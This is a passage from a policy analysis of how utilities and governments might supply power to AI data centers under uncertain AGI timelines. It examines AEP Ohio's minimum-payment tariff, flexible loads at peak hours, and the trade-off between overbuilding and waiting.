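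An early AGI date alone does not justify the policy in any of these examples. AGI that came next year but used little power would be no reason for emergency orders about electricity.

### A data center that closes after five years

Utilities often recover the cost of power plants and lines over 20 to 30 years because the equipment lasts for decades. *Large load tariffs*, Hertz-Shargel's analysis of 20 sets of utility terms for large customers, found that minimum contracts were far shorter. If a customer leaves after its contract ends but before the utility has recovered these costs, the utility's shareholders or its other customers have to cover the rest.

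Regulators have responded with tariffs that require minimum payments. E3's *Understanding the Drivers of Rising Electricity Rates* (2026) counts at least 38 new tariffs for large customers since 2018, 30 of them from 2025 and 2026. The New Mexico commission's survey calls them the strongest protection now available against the cost of failed projects.

One of the best documented belongs to AEP Ohio, the utility for much of central Ohio. The Public Utilities Commission of Ohio (PUCO) approved the tariff in July 2025 to protect other customers from the cost of underused equipment, according to PUCO (2025). AEP Ohio's *Data Center Tariff* applies these terms to new data centers of 25 megawatts or more:

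- The contract covers a growth period of up to four years, plus eight more years.
- A large data center pays each month for at least 85 percent of the capacity in its contract, even if it uses none. The minimum in AEP Ohio's general tariff had been 60 percent, according to Utility Dive.
- Five years after the growth period, the customer can leave by paying 36 months of minimum charges.
- A customer without both a strong credit rating and large cash reserves must provide a guarantee or collateral worth half of all the minimum charges in the contract.
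- A developer that cancels before opening, or delays by more than a year, repays the full cost of the build-out.

Paying the exit fee to leave the contract early saves the customer nothing. With a four-year growth period, the customer can first do this at the end of year nine. The fee equals three years of minimum charges, which the customer would also owe by staying through year 12, when the contract ends.

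To see how much protection this gives, suppose AEP Ohio builds transmission for a one-gigawatt data center. AMP and Buckeye Power (2025), two power suppliers that supported a strict tariff, told the commission that 4,500 megawatts of data centers could conceivably require $10 billion of new transmission. That is about $2.2 billion per gigawatt. If the utility recovers the money over 30 years and pays 8 percent a year for financing, the level yearly charge is:

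*$2.2 billion × 0.08 ÷ (1 − 1.08⁻³⁰) = about $195 million*

Assume the data center would pay exactly this amount at full capacity. It uses 50, 65, 80 and 90 percent of its capacity in the first four years, which is the slowest growth the tariff allows. It uses 100 percent in the fifth year and then closes.

With no minimum-payment contract, its payments stop. Under AEP Ohio's terms, it owes $166 million a year, 85 percent of the full charge, for seven more years, or $1.16 billion in total. The table shows how much of the $2.2 billion is left for other customers to pay, with all payments discounted at the same 8 percent because money received later is worth less than money today.

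| What happens to the capacity | No minimum payments | AEP Ohio's terms |
|---|---|---|
| Nobody else ever uses it | $1.6 billion | $1.0 billion |
| Another customer takes all of it from year 13 | $0.9 billion | $0.3 billion |

About $0.2 billion of each figure is the shortfall from the growth period, when the data center paid for only part of its capacity.

The contract brings in about $0.6 billion whether or not anyone replaces the data center. It also gives the utility seven years to find a new customer, and the new customer matters more than the contract. If demand for AI is strong, someone will probably want a gigawatt of capacity in central Ohio. In a long slump, the utility may find no one, and other customers would then pay nearly half of the original cost even though the data center's owner had met every obligation. Even a customer that used its full capacity until the contract ended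 in year 12 would leave about $0.9 billion unpaid if nobody replaced it.

AMP and Buckeye Power's cost estimate may be too high. If the transmission cost a third as much, every amount in the table would fall by two thirds, but the proportions would stay the same.

The owner might also go bankrupt. In this example, the minimum charges over 12 years total $1.8 billion, so the tariff would require $0.9 billion in collateral from a developer with weak credit. If AEP Ohio still held all of that collateral in year five, it could cover more than three quarters of the remaining payments. A company with strong credit ratings and over $9 billion in cash would not have to provide collateral, which is reasonable as long as its finances stay that strong for 12 years.

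Exit fees and collateral do not automatically go to other customers. Under the agreement behind the tariff, as Power Magazine quotes it, AEP Ohio records them as a liability and then proposes to the commission what to do with them.

### What happened to the requests

AEP Ohio had requests for 30,000 megawatts of data centers in central Ohio, about three times its record demand from all customers. It had stopped connecting new ones in March 2023. After the tariff took effect, it asked developers to show that they controlled their sites and to pay up to $100,000 for a formal study. Requests fell to about 13,000 megawatts. When AEP Ohio then offered contracts, developers signed for 5,642 megawatts, or 19 percent of the original total, according to The Marietta Times' *AEP Ohio says new data center tariff is working* (2026).

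AEP Ohio presents the shrinking of its project list as proof that the tariff screened out speculative projects. The size of the first drop supports that claim, since a developer with a real billion-dollar project would not give up over a $100,000 fee. The second drop is harder to interpret because the list would lose both speculative projects and real ones that moved to another state, such as Indiana. The Buckeye Institute's *Undermining Ohio's Competitive Edge* (2026) argues that the tariff's minimum charges and exit penalties risk driving investment out of Ohio.

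The Ohio Manufacturers' Association disputes the starting figure of 30,000 megawatts. Its president told the newspaper that AEP Ohio had claimed that figure to the media but never used it as a planning forecast. The association has challenged the tariff in the Ohio Supreme Court, arguing that the utility gave regulators no concrete evidence of the demand. The state's consumer advocate defended the tariff in a March 2026 brief, according to Scioto Post's *Battle at the Supreme Court* (2026).

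About two thirds of the data-center capacity AEP Ohio has under contract is exempt from the tariff for now. The company signed those contracts, for 12,219 megawatts, before the new terms applied.

The smaller number of contracts did not immediately correct the forecasts either. In September 2025, AEP Ohio's parent company told PJM to expect 11.1 gigawatts from the projects that had paid for studies. AEP (2025) multiplies 13.0 gigawatts of requests by the 85 percent minimum payment to get this figure. But the 85 percent sets how much a customer must pay and is not evidence that the customer will open. Two months later, AEP Ohio sent developers the study results (AEP Ohio (2025)), and they signed contracts for less than half of the 13 gigawatts. Multiplying the signed amount by 85 percent gives 4.8 gigawatts.

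AEP expected that load to start growing in 2031, so PJM has time to correct the figure before it buys generating capacity for those years. Overstated forecasts can also affect current bills. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association's *Utility spin is cheap. The consequences are not* (2026) reports that the state commission's staff found inflated load growth in one of AEP Ohio's transmission charges, partly because the utility had counted data centers more than once. It also reports that AEP accepted the corrected numbers.

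### Power plants and other costs

AEP Ohio's tariff mainly concerns transmission. In states where the utility also builds the power plants, a data center that leaves early can cost more. *Beyond the Headlines* (Bertolacini, Ramirez and colleagues, 2026) models a case in which Dominion Energy builds plants and lines for a 100-megawatt data center in Virginia that never arrives. Other customers would lose $415 million under the utility's old tariff and $57 million under its new one. The new tariff requires 14 years of minimum charges and $1.5 million of collateral per megawatt, and the model counts the collateral in addition to the charges. If the costs grew in proportion, a one-gigawatt site would leave a loss of $4.15 billion under the old tariff or $570 million under the new one. CloudHQ, a data-center developer, funded the study, though E3, the consultancy that produced it, states that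 the conclusions are its own.

In Louisiana, regulators allowed the utility Entergy to build three gas plants for a Meta data center in Richland Parish. The plants should last 30 years, but the original contract runs for 15. According to S&P Global, an association of large industrial customers warned that the data center would raise Entergy's electricity needs in the state by about 30 percent and expose existing ratepayers to unprecedented financial risk.

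On the day regulators approved the plants, Meta changed the data center's financing, leaving itself with a 20 percent stake in the holding company. Earthjustice's *Consumer Groups Alarmed as Louisiana PSC Declines to Take Up Probe* argues that the new arrangement lets Meta walk away after four years. Entergy says that Meta will pay its full cost of service and that its agreements will bring other customers about $2.65 billion in benefits.

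A planner quoted by BIZ Magazine considered the deal close to "no-regrets" because Entergy could use the plants in 2041 to replace old ones that Louisiana would have to retire anyway. This is a good argument if Meta stays for 15 years and the state still wants gas plants then. He also called the plants "a gift paid for by Meta", which is fully true only if Meta's contract covers their whole cost in half their lifetime.

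A data center that stays can also raise other people's bills if it pays less than it costs to serve. In the Virginia model's main case, a data center that opened as planned paid $37 million more than it cost to serve. The result ranged from a $166 million surplus to a $92 million shortfall, depending on the price of the power supply.

Bertolacini and colleagues also cite Berkeley Lab research finding that growth in electricity use tended to lower a state's average prices between 2019 and 2024. Higher sales spread utilities' fixed costs more widely, so each customer paid a smaller share. That effect is strongest where the grid has spare capacity. Once a utility has to build expensive new plants, additional customers can raise average prices instead. In PJM's region, E3 lists data centers among several causes of higher capacity prices, along with market rules and power plant closures. Synapse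 Energy Economics' *In the Dark*, a study of Mississippi, raises serious concerns about the assumptions behind Entergy's promised savings there.

Costs can also shift in Ohio, where data centers can buy electricity from competing suppliers and later return to AEP Ohio's default service. Their return could leave the utility buying a lot of power at short notice. In 2026 the state utilities commission required data centers to give 180 days' notice and pay the full cost of the power AEP Ohio buys for them (PUCO).

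### Data centers that can use less at peak times

A utility can also reduce the risk by building less. The grid has spare capacity except at peak hours, so a data center that cuts its power use during those hours may not need new power plants.

*Rethinking Load Growth* (Norris, Profeta and colleagues, 2025), a Duke University study, estimated how much new load the grid could serve if new customers cut their use when demand was highest. It used nine years of hourly demand from 22 grid areas, which together account for 95 percent of the country's peak demand. It added a constant new load to every hour and measured how much of the combined demand would exceed each area's highest past demand for the season. The new customers would have to give up that excess.

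| Share of yearly use given up | New load the grid could serve | Hours a year with some reduction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25% | 76 GW | 85 |
| 0.5% | 98 GW | 177 |
| 1% | 126 GW | 366 |
| 5% | 215 GW | 1,848 |

Cutting a one-gigawatt data center's annual electricity use by 0.25 percent would save about 22 gigawatt-hours, the same as shutting it down completely for 22 hours. The cuts would be spread over about 85 hours, in periods averaging 1.7 hours. On average, at least half of the new load could keep running in 88 percent of the affected hours.

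Norris and colleagues did not check whether power lines could carry the electricity to the new sites, or how quickly power plants could adjust. They write that their results are not an accurate estimate of how much load the system could add. They also left out the reserve plants that grid operators keep beyond the highest past demand, which could make their results too low.

The national totals also combine very different regional figures. At 0.5 percent, PJM could take 18 gigawatts, while ERCOT could take 10, only a twentieth of the demand in ERCOT's first group study.

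Developers would have to give up very little. A data center that gave up 0.25 percent of its power use each year would lose about 18 days of full operation over 20 years. This is plainly worthwhile if it lets the data center open a year earlier, provided that it can reduce its use on short notice. Some will do so by running backup generators, which pollutes the air nearby. Savalia (2026), in *What data center developers need to know about FERC's large load directives*, expects that customers who are ready to cut their use will get power first.

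Flexibility is valuable in all four cases because it lets data centers connect to the grid sooner, while the utility is still building, if demand is strong, and leaves the utility with fewer idle plants to pay for if demand is weak.

### The policies compared

The table judges each policy by whether its likely benefits in that case would justify its cost and risk.

| Policy | AGI soon, heavy power | AGI soon, modest power | AGI late, strong demand | AGI late, weak demand | Reason |
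|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permitting reform | Yes, mostly for later sites | Yes | Yes | Yes, if it covers all industries | Factories and ordinary power plants benefit too |
| New transmission | Partly, since many lines come too late | Partly | Yes | Only for lines with other users | Lines can take a decade to build and last for several |
| Faster large-load connection | Yes | Yes, with minimum payments | Yes | Only with minimum payments | Studies are cheap, but a line to an empty site is not |
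| Federal land leases | Yes, with security terms | Partly | Partly | Harmless if the developer pays | Land does not provide power, but leases can impose conditions |
| Keeping old plants open | Yes, for a few years | No | Yes, until replacements open | No | It works quickly, but customers pay every month |
| Tax credits and loans for AI companies | Only if private money runs short | No | No | No | Companies can pay when demand is strong, and the public loses when it is weak |
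| Loans for makers of grid equipment | Yes | Partly | Yes | Partly | The existing grid needs replacement parts anyway |
| National gigawatt targets | Partly | No | Partly | No | A fixed number suits only one level of demand |

The policies that do well in every column also serve people who have nothing to do with AI. About 70 percent of American transmission lines are more than 25 years old, according to federal figures cited by Bertolacini and colleagues, and large transformers were already 38 to 40 years old on average in 2014. Utilities will need new equipment even if every AI company fails. But a line built for a single remote data center may have no other use.

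Tax credits for AI companies are a poor policy if AGI comes late, because they help companies most when they need help least. *The Compute Coalition* offers evidence against them even though it favors building data centers quickly. In its financial model, removing typical state tax incentives would hurt an American site about 60 percent as much as a one-year delay. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy conclude that subsidies have to be very large to make much difference. A government that wants more data centers could get further by shortening the wait for power, at less cost to taxpayers.

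National targets are harmless unless someone builds to meet them. If officials announce a target of 50 gigawatts and demand turns out to be 25, they can easily revise the target, but a utility that has already built power lines for 50 gigawatts cannot undo the construction.

### What can be undone

A government that is unsure about AGI should prefer measures it can reverse. Emergency orders for old power plants are among the easiest to end because they expire automatically, but the money spent under them is harder to recover. Ohio customers paid AEP Ohio $74.5 million for its share of operating costs at two 1950s coal plants that lost money in 2018 and 2019. In April 2026 the Ohio Supreme Court unanimously refused them a refund, according to WYSU's *Ohio Supreme Court rejects $74.5 million refund for coal plant riders* (2026). The case shows how customers can keep paying for an old plant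 after it stops being profitable, though these charges did not come from a federal emergency order.

Closing a plant is also hard to reverse, because the owner may dismantle it and lose the staff. This is a reason to keep the plant available for a year or two while regulators find out whether the forecast demand is real, but not to renew the orders indefinitely.

Congress can repeal a tax credit for future projects, but it will rarely recover what companies have already claimed. Loans and guarantees bind the government until the borrower repays. Faster procedures for studying large electricity customers and rules for environmental reviews are both easy to change, but if a project skips its review, any damage it does to land or water may be permanent.

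Leases on federal land can last for decades, which is a risk if AGI comes late. The government can limit that risk by setting terms for the end of the lease, as Biden did when he required developers to pay for removing their buildings. It could also set deadlines for starting construction, so that developers could not hold land for years while waiting for demand.

Waiting also has permanent effects, because a state that spends three years deciding on a transmission line cannot recover that time if demand turns out to be strong.

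### Is it better to overbuild or to wait?

Some people who take AGI forecasts seriously accept that the country may build too much and think it should go ahead anyway. They reason that an idle substation costs a known amount of money, while losing the lead in AI could let an authoritarian government control the world's most powerful technology, perhaps irreversibly. Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy warn that such governments could use AI for repression at home and military dominance abroad. They also think an AI race led by authoritarian states would carry a greater risk of catastrophic accidents, because those states tend to hide their failures.

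A calculation shows why this argument is powerful. If the country builds transmission for 50 gigawatts of data centers at $2.2 billion per gigawatt and half of it never finds a user, $55 billion is wasted. If losing the lead would cost the country $10 trillion, the whole program is still worthwhile if it lowers the chance of losing by just 0.55 percentage points.

The weakness of this calculation is that nobody knows the cost of losing or how much the extra power would help. If losing would cost $1 trillion, the program has to lower the chance of losing by 5.5 percentage points to justify its cost. If China is limited more by chips than by electricity, additional American power lines may hardly change the odds. People could also use the same arithmetic to justify almost any project they connect to the race.

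The case for deliberate overbuilding also requires that a lost lead be permanent. AI companies have repeatedly overtaken one another since 2024, and a country that fell a year behind might catch up in the same way. Catching up would be much harder if the first AGI could rapidly improve itself or give its owner a decisive military advantage. The case therefore depends on AGI coming soon, needing a great deal of power, and giving the winner a lasting advantage, and it relies on the forecasts more than any other argument in this debate.

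*The Compute Coalition* itself contains evidence that a delay might not help authoritarian states much. A one-year delay drops the United States to fifth in its ranking of countries for data-center investment, behind the United Arab Emirates, Finland, Canada and India, the last three of which are democracies. A data center in Finland would not give China control of AI, although American companies and the American government would still lose something.

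Critics of the build-out question who makes the forecasts and who pays if they are wrong. The Ohio Manufacturers' Association (2026) points out that competitive companies invest at their shareholders' risk, while a monopoly utility can recover a bad investment through its customers' rates. An AI company that predicts enormous demand gets power sooner, and a utility that accepts the prediction gets to build more. If the demand never appears, much of the loss can fall on households that had no part in the forecast.

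Anthropic's forecast of rapid progress proved roughly right, though it also served the company's interests. That incentive is a good reason to make the people who believe a forecast bear more of the risk that it is wrong.

They can afford to do so for transmission. In the Ohio example, 12 years of minimum charges come to $1.8 billion, less than 4 percent of the $50 billion that OpenAI expected to pay for a gigawatt of data centers. *The Compute Coalition*'s estimate, scaled up to a gigawatt, puts the cost of a one-year delay at more than $5 billion. A developer would therefore do better to pay the entire $2.2 billion for transmission in advance than wait another year. The country could build as fast as the people worried about China want, and investors would pay for most of the mistakes.

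Smaller developers without good credit would find these terms harder to meet, and new power plants would add to the cost. Investors may also decline to finance some projects that would benefit the country. If national security is the reason to build them, federal taxpayers have a stronger obligation to pay than the electricity customers of central Ohio.

Competition between states makes this hard to carry out. A developer who dislikes Ohio's terms can look for a state with weaker ones, as the Buckeye Institute warns. National minimum terms would remove that option, but they would also reduce states' control over retail electricity. FERC has just told PJM that its plan intruded too far on that control.
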